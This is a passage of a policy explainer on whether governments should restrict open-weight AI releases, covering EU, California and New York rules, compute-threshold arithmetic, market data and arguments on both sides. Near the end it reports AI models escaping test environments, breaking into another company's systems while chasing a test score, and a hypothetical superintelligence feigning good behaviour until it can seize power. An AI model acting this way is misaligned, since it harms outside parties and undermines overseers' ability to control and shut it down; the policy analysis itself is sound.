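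Many open-weight models do not qualify for this exemption because of their licences. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that ban commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify. Muse Spark Open's limited commercial terms probably do not, and Kimi K3's revenue threshold seems to pose the same problem.

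The Act's lighter rules for open-source developers do not apply to a model it classes as carrying systemic risk, even if the licence is perfect, as Constantin pointed out about Muse Spark 1.3. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The lighter rules therefore cover ordinary models but not those near the frontier, which are the ones in dispute.

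A developer can also avoid the European rules by staying out of the European market. Meta's licence terms for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. The terms could do little to stop them from obtaining copies.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the European figure. Any developer of such a model must publish a report on it when making it available, and must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

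Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework. This makes a promise like Meta's enforceable, because California can take a large developer to court if it publishes conditions for releasing a frontier model and then ignores them. But the company writes the conditions, and may weaken them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

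SB 53 treats open and closed models alike in most respects. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so publishing weights requires the same report as opening a paid service. Large developers must explain how they protect their weights from theft, but this applies only to unreleased weights, so it does not conflict with open release. The law does not give the state power to block a release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Supporters of open weights saw that requirement as a threat, and Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

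New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that it be amended. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban on deployment and brought the act close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

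Neither state's position is completely secure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, although an order cannot repeal a statute by itself. Other states have kept legislating. Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, and that OpenAI then endorsed a version without that requirement.

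### A worked example

The compute thresholds are easier to understand with numbers. A standard approximation for training is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per active parameter.

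Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is just above the European presumption and about one-eighth of the American thresholds. If the developer publishes the weights in the EU under an open-source licence, it must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, with any argument that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute;
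- prepare the technical documentation and the information for other companies, since the open-source exemption no longer applies;
- adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary of training content;
- evaluate the model, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- keep the model and its infrastructure secure;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

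Some of these duties work poorly for open-weight models. A developer can protect the weights from theft only until it publishes them. It can report only the incidents it hears about, because it cannot see most use of the model. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but that would remove only the official download.

People who download and adapt the model mostly have no obligations as model providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

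In California, the developer has no obligations under SB 53 for this model, however large the company's revenue, and the same will be true in New York from January. A model with the same number of active parameters would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

A model's total parameter count can also mislead, because the formula uses only active parameters. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, so it would cross the European threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens. Meta's announcement gives no token count. Trial-and-error training after the main run adds more compute, so the formula gives a first estimate and cannot settle a close case.

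### Whether anyone has to publish weights

None of these three laws requires a developer to publish weights, and no other jurisdiction appears to require it. The closest provision in the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the Commission must protect trade secrets.

Public funders can make openness a condition of their grants, though this binds only the organisations that take the money. The EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, which in 2024 awarded money and supercomputer time to four European startups, required the winners either to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings, so a winner could comply without releasing weights. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million in August 2025 to a project led by Ai2 to build fully open models for science.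 Openness is the purpose of that grant, and Ai2 already developed its models openly.

Competition authorities have not forced companies to publish model weights either. In September 2025 a US court ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The order did not cover the weights of Google's AI models, and sharing data with selected rivals is far narrower than releasing it to the public. An older precedent for a broad remedy is a 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge to most American companies. By contrast, in US consumer-protection cases the Federal Trade Commission has required companies such as Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

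The main parties to the 2026 dispute do not ask for a general duty to publish. The July letter contains no such request, and Zuckerberg wants fewer obligations on developers. The more serious proposals cover only publicly funded work. The Free Software Foundation Europe has campaigned since 2017 for governments to release the software they pay for, under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!", and the same reasoning extends easily to models that taxpayers fund. A competition lawyer could try to argue that a dominant model is a facility rivals cannot do without, but that would be difficult while several companies sell models of similar quality.

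The objections to a general duty to release models are much stronger than the objections to a funding condition. A duty would force companies to release dangerous models along with harmless ones unless it had a safety exception, and applying that exception would require tests that the two sides already disagree about. It would also weaken the incentive to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, since competitors could offer the same model and pay only to run it. In the United States, developers would probably also claim compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. A funder avoids most of these problems because it can decide in advance which models are safe enough to release, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse the grant.

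## The case against restricting open release

The disagreement is about whether governments should stop companies from publishing weights. Opponents of restrictions make several arguments that rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others. The case against a restriction also depends on its scope. A ban on all open weights would have far greater downsides than a rule covering only the few most capable models, and some of the arguments below are strong against the ban but weak against the narrower rule.

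### Access and cost

Supporters of open weights argue that most work does not need the best model. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to a published model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it, and people who cannot afford frontier prices get useful AI. The July letter, which Microsoft (2026) hosts, argues that American leadership depends more on AI spreading into every sector than on any one frontier model.

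Purchasing records support the claim about demand. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports figures from Ramp, a business payments company. Claude Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, although it was then widely thought to be the most advanced model on sale.

Open models cost about a fifth as much as closed ones on average, according to an estimate from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that open models averaged $0.13 per million tokens in September 2026, while closed ones averaged about $0.70. Part of the gap probably exists because buyers send easier jobs to smaller models.

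Comparisons on the same task are rarer. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models from July were given the same work. The two best performers were Fable 5, at $48.99, and Kimi K3, at $11.99. Kimi K3 cost about three-quarters less, but this is the result of only one experiment.

Prices per token can exaggerate the saving. TheZvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's benchmark scores all came from running it at maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. A model that costs a quarter as much per token but uses twice as many tokens saves half the money.

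Some companies report large savings from open-weight models. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) describes Lindy, a 25-person startup in San Francisco whose monthly AI bill had exceeded its payroll. Lindy switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June and said its costs fell by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending almost in half while its usage kept growing. A limit on only the most capable models might leave much of this use unaffected, though a low threshold would cover K3.

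### How much people rely on Chinese models

The published figures range from under 4% to 89%, mainly because they measure different things. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads of about 1,500 language models from Hugging Face, and The Decoder reproduces a broader count for 2025. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, counts tokens. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's figure for American companies' token use on that marketplace. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates spending from a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies.

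| Measure | Period | Chinese models | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model downloads from Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million American, 163 million European | Lambert and Brand |
| Hugging Face downloads of models in their first year | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% American | The Decoder |
| OpenRouter tokens, all users | 2–8 November 2026 | 55% | 45% for all other countries | 凤凰网 |
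| OpenRouter tokens, US companies | July 2026 | About 60% | Less than 10% a year earlier | eWeek |
| US companies' spending on open models | September 2026 | 89% | 7% for Meta's Llama | 岳 |
| US companies' spending on all models | September 2026 | About 3.6% | Open models of all countries: 4% | Calculated from Menlo Ventures |

The last row multiplies two of Menlo's estimates: open models take 4% of American companies' model spending, and Chinese models take 89% of that. Menlo also puts open models at 19% of usage. The large difference between usage and spending follows from the average prices:

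(0.19 × $0.13) ÷ (0.19 × $0.13 + 0.81 × $0.70) ≈ 4%

American companies therefore use Chinese models for a good deal of inexpensive work, but nearly all their AI spending goes to American laboratories. OpenRouter's data exaggerate the shift because the service attracts developers who shop around, and it handles only a fraction of the world's AI use. Download counts are also imprecise, because automated software fetches the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve millions of people counts once. Lambert and Brand also found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of downloads, so the totals are weak evidence of demand for models like K3.

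Spending figures don't capture all of the reliance on open-weight models, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines may pay no one for the model. Customers of an American product may also not know which model it uses. 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models in their services. Nolan adds that Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review that had previously run on Claude, and that the legal software company Harvey built its latest model on K3.

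### Rivalry among suppliers

A few closed suppliers could raise prices or dictate terms, but open weights let any hosting company compete with them. The market is concentrated. Menlo estimates that Anthropic takes 55% of what companies spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. In January, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, described "an emerging oligopoly".

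But open models have not yet taken much business from the leading AI companies. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looked at customers who pay for model-serving platforms, its best available proxy for use of open and Chinese models. These customers made up 5.8% of businesses that spent anything on AI in June, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for AI-spending businesses overall. They are heavy AI users adding cheaper models to what they already buy. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, saw no sign of the broad price cuts that a real loss of customers would probably force.

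The argument rests mostly on what open models might do, and on the bargaining power they give buyers who never switch to them. Companies that sell closed models also compete hard with each other. Google's share, for example, fell from 21% to 9% in a year.

### Customer control

One argument against restricting open release is that it gives users control, because a downloaded copy is private and permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only way an AI "can truly be the user's property". *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a forum for people who run models themselves, found practical motives such as privacy and predictable costs. It concluded that open models give people autonomy within the limits of their hardware more than they democratise AI.

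Few companies use this control fully. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports Menlo's finding that 10% of AI developers trained a model further for their own purposes in 2026, up from 6% the year before, and that 91% of those relied on an outside partner. This weakens the argument only somewhat, because control is partly insurance against losing access to a model. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June had little reason to consider that risk a month earlier.

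### Independent research

Scientists need to repeat each other's experiments, which is difficult when a company can alter or retire the model they used. Researchers can archive published weights, so others can run exactly the same model years later.

Restricting open release would affect a lot of research. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million scientific papers and used classifiers to separate those that had used a language model from those that only mentioned one. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

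However, Dunivin warns against reading this as a scientific movement towards openness. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in the single-family papers, and Llama's share fell between 2025 and 2026. Papers with authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. Many researchers may have chosen a model because it was good, cheap and worked well in their language. Using an open-weight model can still make their papers easier to reproduce, but the figures aren't evidence that they chose it for reproducibility.

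### Protection against concentrated power

If AI becomes essential to work and government, whoever controls access to it can deny it to competitors, critics or foreign countries. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* raises this concern in connection with Anthropic's legal fight with the US Department of War, along with the question of why any country would let one American company or government control its relationship to such a technology. Safety rules raise a similar concern, because a government can use its power to block dangerous releases against those it merely dislikes. Licensing could also favour companies that can afford the paperwork.

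Published weights protect against a cutoff but do little about the concentration of computing power. Someone who wants to run K3 for a million people still needs a data centre, and most data centres belong to some of the world's largest companies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that the frontier has outgrown any single university and calls for a shared research institution with frontier-scale computing, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. On that view, a right to publish is necessary but not nearly enough. Published weights also protect everyone from a cutoff, including people a government has good reason to cut off.

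### Would restrictions send the world to Chinese models?

Opponents of restrictions argue that if American companies may not publish their weights, people around the world who want cheap models they can adapt will use Chinese ones, and China will gain influence over the tools, standards and hardware that other countries adopt. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) observed that American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. USCC describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which attracts more users.

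Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. At the time, no American rule stopped anyone from publishing models, and the White House was urging companies to do so. Chinese developers won those users by releasing better models more often. Restricting open release could widen their lead, but they gained it while American companies were free to publish.

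The same report has better evidence for the argument. Lambert and Brand compared large models' downloads with the number they would expect for a model of that size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times that number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of it. People adopt American open models when good ones exist, so a rule that stopped such releases would probably lead some of those users to switch to Chinese models, though fewer would switch if the rule covered only models far more capable than gpt-oss-120b.

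Dependence on a Chinese developer's open weights would give it less leverage than a closed supplier has, because it cannot withdraw weights that someone has already downloaded. Its influence would come through the next version, and through software and chips designed around its models. This argument about dependence also holds only if China keeps publishing weights. President Xi endorsed openness in July, but his commerce ministry's talks about limiting foreign access became public the same month.

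Restricting Chinese models inside the United States would have different effects. Some American users would move to closed American models and pay more. Others might turn to obscure hosts that are harder to supervise.

### Countries that cannot train their own models

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions would fall hardest on poorer countries. Gomes cites a count of cloud computing regions equipped with GPUs, the chips that run most AI, which found 49 in China and the United States and 52 in the rest of the world. The United States alone holds about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's GPU clusters, and China around 15%. Other countries can rarely train a capable model, but they can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own languages and laws.

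Gomes expects people who lose legal access to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers beyond Western regulation. The evidence for this is indirect. The paper cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but they do not measure what happens when weights become unavailable. The survey was about public AI tools that employers had banned.

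Another difficulty is that the cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so a poor country might do well enough by renting. Gomes replies that renting replaces a shortage of hardware with dependence on a foreign platform, which would still handle the country's data. This reply is fair for a tax office or a health ministry, but less persuasive for a small business that just wants the cheapest service.

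The argument is strong against a general ban but much weaker against a limit on the most capable models, because the models that a poorly equipped country can run are small. Gomes acknowledges that these may fall below the thresholds for the EU's heaviest duties. Most of these countries lack the hardware to run K3, whether or not the law allows it. A frontier limit could still hurt them if developers stopped making small versions of large models, but a developer can keep its largest model closed and publish a smaller one distilled from it.

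### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who advised the White House before joining OpenAI, provoked a sharp economic argument in July with a post on X the day after K3's announcement (full text in onusoz, 2026). Ball does not ask for a ban, which he calls "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion", and writes that he might accept open weights at K3's level of risk.

His first claim is that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, by deterring investment in chips and data centres. He was teasing the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible and tend to like open weights. His reasoning, in an essay that Willison (2026) quoted in June, is that laboratories have only a few months after a release to recover much of their training costs before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Palladium adds that research and training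 can account for over half of a major laboratory's computing costs, and that a company hosting someone else's open model doesn't have to pay for either.

Suppose a model costs $1.2 billion to train and earns $250 million a month, after running costs, until an open model matches it. With an eight-month lead, it earns $2 billion and the laboratory makes a profit. With a four-month lead, it earns $1 billion and the laboratory loses money, although customers valued the model just as much each month. These numbers are invented, but the change in the lead is realistic. In *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert (2026) thought K3 had cut the lead from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

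Ball also claims that a world dominated by open weights probably ends in "full AI communism". He argues that if nobody can profit from training models, the state will have to pay for them and will provide AI as "digital public infrastructure". As evidence, he says that China already describes AI as a public good, and that while he was in government, supposed accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models and give them away.

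### The replies to Ball

Six days later, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that generally favours markets, replied in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that Ball had mistaken a commodity for communism. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be excluded, but a state does not have to supply it. Private companies pay for much of Linux, the free operating system, because they make money from phones and cloud services that run on it.

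Stout also presents Ball with a dilemma. If customers keep paying for frontier models, free substitutes are little threat. If they switch, they have decided that those models weren't worth the price. But the invented example above shows how both arguments can fail. Customers may be willing to pay for a better model, but competitors may imitate it before its developer recovers the cost, which is much the same problem that leads governments to grant patents.

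Ball's mechanism is therefore sound, but there is little sign of it so far. According to Menlo, the three largest laboratories' share of companies' AI spending rose from 50% to 69% in a year when open models' share of usage also rose. In September, those laboratories' revenue was running at $122.7 billion a year, more than the $102.5 billion that Menlo estimates the whole industry was spending on developing models. Because these figures measure revenue and not profit, they cannot prove that training pays for itself, but they are hard to reconcile with a collapse in the incentive to invest.

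Lambert accepts Ball's first claim and welcomes the result. He argues that lower profits at the leading laboratories would slow development of the most transformative systems, spread AI through more of the economy and give society more time to solve the problems it creates. He still wants the best models to stay closed for several months before open ones match them, so his position supports open release slightly behind the frontier more than immediate release of every model.

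The claim about communism is the weaker one. Nvidia, Meta and Alibaba fund open models with money from their other businesses, and DeepSeek was seeking about $7.4 billion from investors in August, according to Nolan. Ball is right that some supporters of open weights, including Konwinski, want public money for training, but governments fund much scientific research without becoming the sole supplier of the results.

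Stout thinks a complaint under trade law is more plausible, on the grounds that China is dumping, or selling below cost to ruin foreign competitors. He doubts it would succeed, because a company that gives its models away has no obvious way to raise prices later. Moonshot may have a way, since nothing obliges it to publish its next model, and Nolan cites a Reuters report that it was negotiating for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting K3.

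### How far weights resemble open-source software

Stout's Linux example and the July letter both depend on a comparison between open-weight models and open-source software, and the commercial part of that comparison is strong. Anyone can copy a weight file at almost no cost, build a product on it, or offer to host it, and customers can change hosts without changing models.

Open weights let researchers inspect a model more closely than a closed service does, but they are harder to inspect than source code. Source code is written instructions, so a programmer can find the line that checks a password and see whether it is wrong. A weight file contains billions of numbers and no such line. Researchers can test the model's behaviour and measure what happens inside it, but they cannot rule out a hidden flaw by reading the file.

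Outsiders can repair open-source software more easily than open-weight models. A programmer can often correct a few lines, run the tests and send the correction back to the project. Linux improves this way, with outsiders writing parts of each new version. Someone who finds a fault in a model has to train it further, which may change other behaviour, and there is no routine way to merge thousands of people's improvements into one set of weights. Qwen's 100,000 derivatives are mostly separate branches, and Alibaba produces the next version of Qwen itself.

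Outsiders usually can't rebuild an open-weight model, because developers such as Meta keep back the training code, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. A weight file is therefore closer to a finished program than to source code, although fine-tuning makes it much easier to modify than most finished programs. It is also more expensive to use than free software. An extra copy of Linux costs almost nothing to run, while every answer from a large model takes expensive computing, even when the weights are free.

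The comparison is therefore good evidence that companies can build profitable businesses on something they did not pay to create, but it does little to show that public scrutiny will make a model safe. It best fits fully open models such as OLMo, and the models at the centre of the July dispute were not fully open.

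## The case for limits on the most capable models

People who want limits on open-weight release mostly accept that open models are useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. He is concerned about a few very capable models, some of which don't exist yet.

### The argument from irreversible harm

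The core argument has five steps:

1. Some future model will let ordinary criminals or terrorists cause severe harm that they could not cause before, for example by breaking into a power grid or making a dangerous virus.
2. If a developer publishes that model's weights, some of those people will get a copy, remove its safeguards and use it where nobody can see them.
3. The developer cannot recall the weights or correct the copies.
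4. A mistaken release therefore keeps doing damage until defences catch up, so the developer has to get the decision right the first time.
5. For some models the expected damage outweighs the benefit of publishing, so someone should test models first and hold those ones back.

Hardly anyone disputes the third step. The companies that signed the July letter concede it, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from it too. The first two steps are empirical. One is a forecast of what models will be able to do, and the other depends on whether anyone can build safeguards that survive tampering. The fourth depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond, which is also empirical. The last step depends on both facts and a judgement about how much risk is worth taking for wider access.

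The added risk of publishing a model's weights depends on how quickly defenders can respond and what criminals can already download. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model enables $1 billion of damage a month. If the model is closed and its developer cuts off the dangerous use after one month, the expected damage is $50 million. If the weights are public and defenders need twelve months to fix the weaknesses it exploits, the expected damage is $600 million. Publishing would then have to bring $550 million more in benefits than keeping the model closed to be worth it. But if defenders need only two months, the difference falls to $50 million, and if criminals can already download an equally capable model, it nearly disappears.

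Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who does not sell AI models, wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* at the end of July that open models would probably match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within a year. He saw three possible responses: fix enough vulnerable software in time, put up with the damage, or make the open models safe despite their abilities. He thought the last was impossible and expected a mixture of the other two.

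Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worries about superintelligence but is neutral on open weights and would wait before campaigning for limits. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but he thinks governments are far more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, so campaigners should save their political capital until a first small disaster. Criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, but he expects governments to step in long before the internet collapses. He also expects AI to make terrorist attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, though he admits that there might be no attack in between. The model behind the first disaster would also stay in circulation, so his approach works only if that model can't do much more harm than it already has.

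### Three different limits

People often treat three proposals for limiting AI models as one. The first is to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and hold back those that fail. The second is to keep every model above a certain level of ability closed. The third is to exclude models from particular countries, in practice China. The table applies each proposal to the same four hypothetical models.

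| Model | Test all capable models | Keep models above a threshold closed | Exclude by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model with no dangerous abilities | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| American open-weight model, above the threshold, with safeguards nobody can remove | Allowed | Must stay closed | Allowed |
| American open-weight model with dangerous abilities and removable safeguards | Held back | Must stay closed | Allowed |
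| American closed model that fails its safety tests | Held back | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, all support testing. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but wants the government to ban any model, open or closed, that fails its assessment. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a misconfigured cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and the government's voluntary review apparently did not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy sees no reason why planning to publish a model's weights should exempt it from the tests its predecessor needed.

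Mowshowitz is closer to the threshold view. An OpenAI employee known online as roon had argued that nobody can consistently expect human-level AI and also support open release. Mowshowitz replied that this went too far, because a person can support open release up to some level of capability and oppose it above that. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a softer version with several tiers. More advanced models would have to meet stricter conditions, and developers might give the weights of some only to verified users for approved purposes.

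The main supporters of excluding models by country are in the Trump administration, although officials have been vague about how far they would go. The ban they reportedly considered in July was meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead, according to Fortune. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American ...", which Stout reads as a complaint about trade. But Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, which would be a reason to test them. Axios pointed out that the United States then had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

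Banning models by country of origin would do little to prevent the harms described above. A terrorist is unlikely to obey the ban, and an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous. The ban would mostly affect law-abiding users. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

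### What Anthropic asked for

On 27 July, Anthropic published Amodei's answer to the July letter. He first denies that the company has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, then describes two threats.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thinks this threat does not depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

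His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may make these risks worse, because developers have little ability to apply safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the model. He still opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

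Amodei proposes three measures:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling;
- deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The first two are aimed mainly at China's government and the third at misuse and misalignment. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, from testing entirely. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they threaten China too.

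He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also accepts their call for targeted legal and commercial measures on distillation. But he disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases, and gives biology as an example of the second. However, he added the word "necessarily" himself. On safeguards, the signatories had written only that open models let outsiders develop them and that safety "may depend" on letting more people test models.

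The July statement leaves out what should happen to a model that fails. Amodei had addressed this in an essay the month before. He wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that governments should have a failing model's release "blocked or reversed". An open-weight release could only be blocked, because published weights cannot be recalled.

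Amodei (2026) has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the government could then stop a training run as well as a release. That power would apply before a company decided whether to publish anything, so it would affect open and closed developers in much the same way.

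### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's position on testing is closer to Anthropic's than the July letter suggests, which OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's position in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* on 15 July, the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He wanted the federal government to test the most advanced models, and he wanted their developers to face independent audits and report serious incidents.

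After K3, OpenAI warned officials in Washington about powerful open models and about distillation. But a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". In the company's view, it showed that the United States needed a national framework for assessing new models quickly and getting the best tools to people who defend computer systems. Days after the company signed the letter, Sam Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, but said the "right version matters a lot".

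Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI formally asked for mandatory rules on 9 September, after some of its own AI agents had gone rogue. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for Congress to pass capability-based requirements that would cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. He cites OpenAI's signature on the letter and argues that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He says most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier.

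But in the same article Lehane predicts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier, and proposes that developers be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. He does not say whether the rule would cover use after release or only the developer's own use. No developer of a frontier open-weight model could comply with the first version, and the second would leave out most use of an open model.

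The two companies also differ over enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares their proposals from June and finds that the government could block a release under Anthropic's proposal, but the evaluator in OpenAI's could not. This difference remained at the end of November. Parekh notes that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in a new essay for shared limits on how capable AI becomes but named no government role or means of enforcement.

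### Misalignment as a separate reason

A misaligned model can cause harm that nobody intended. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack another company; they did so while trying to do well on a test. People who worry about this kind of behaviour have reasons besides misuse to oppose releasing the strongest models.

One reason for limits is to preserve the ability to shut a model down. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model behind the break-in. If its weights had been public, shutting it down would have required every user to notice the danger and decide to stop using it.

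Retraining is another concern. If researchers learn how to make a very capable model reliably follow human intentions, a closed developer could keep that training in place. But Alexander points out that anyone with the weights could undo it, either deliberately or while training the model for something else. The model could then cause harm that its new owner never wanted.

Misalignment might also come without a useful warning. Alexander is willing to wait on misuse because it would probably cause some smaller disasters first, but not on a superintelligent system planning to seize power, which would have every reason to behave well until it was ready. Mowshowitz adds that once sufficiently advanced models are public, governments could control them only by monitoring what everyone does with their computers. He therefore thinks people would be freer if a few models were withheld.

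The most serious known incidents involved closed models, which complicates this argument. Keeping weights private doesn't make a model aligned, and nobody yet knows how to align models reliably. Open models can misbehave in the same way. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Alexander thinks the danger from misaligned open models is limited for now because they trail the closed frontier by about six months. If the best closed models are aligned, they could use that time to warn people and help them prepare. But it is very uncertain whether closed models are aligned, and the same is true of open models.

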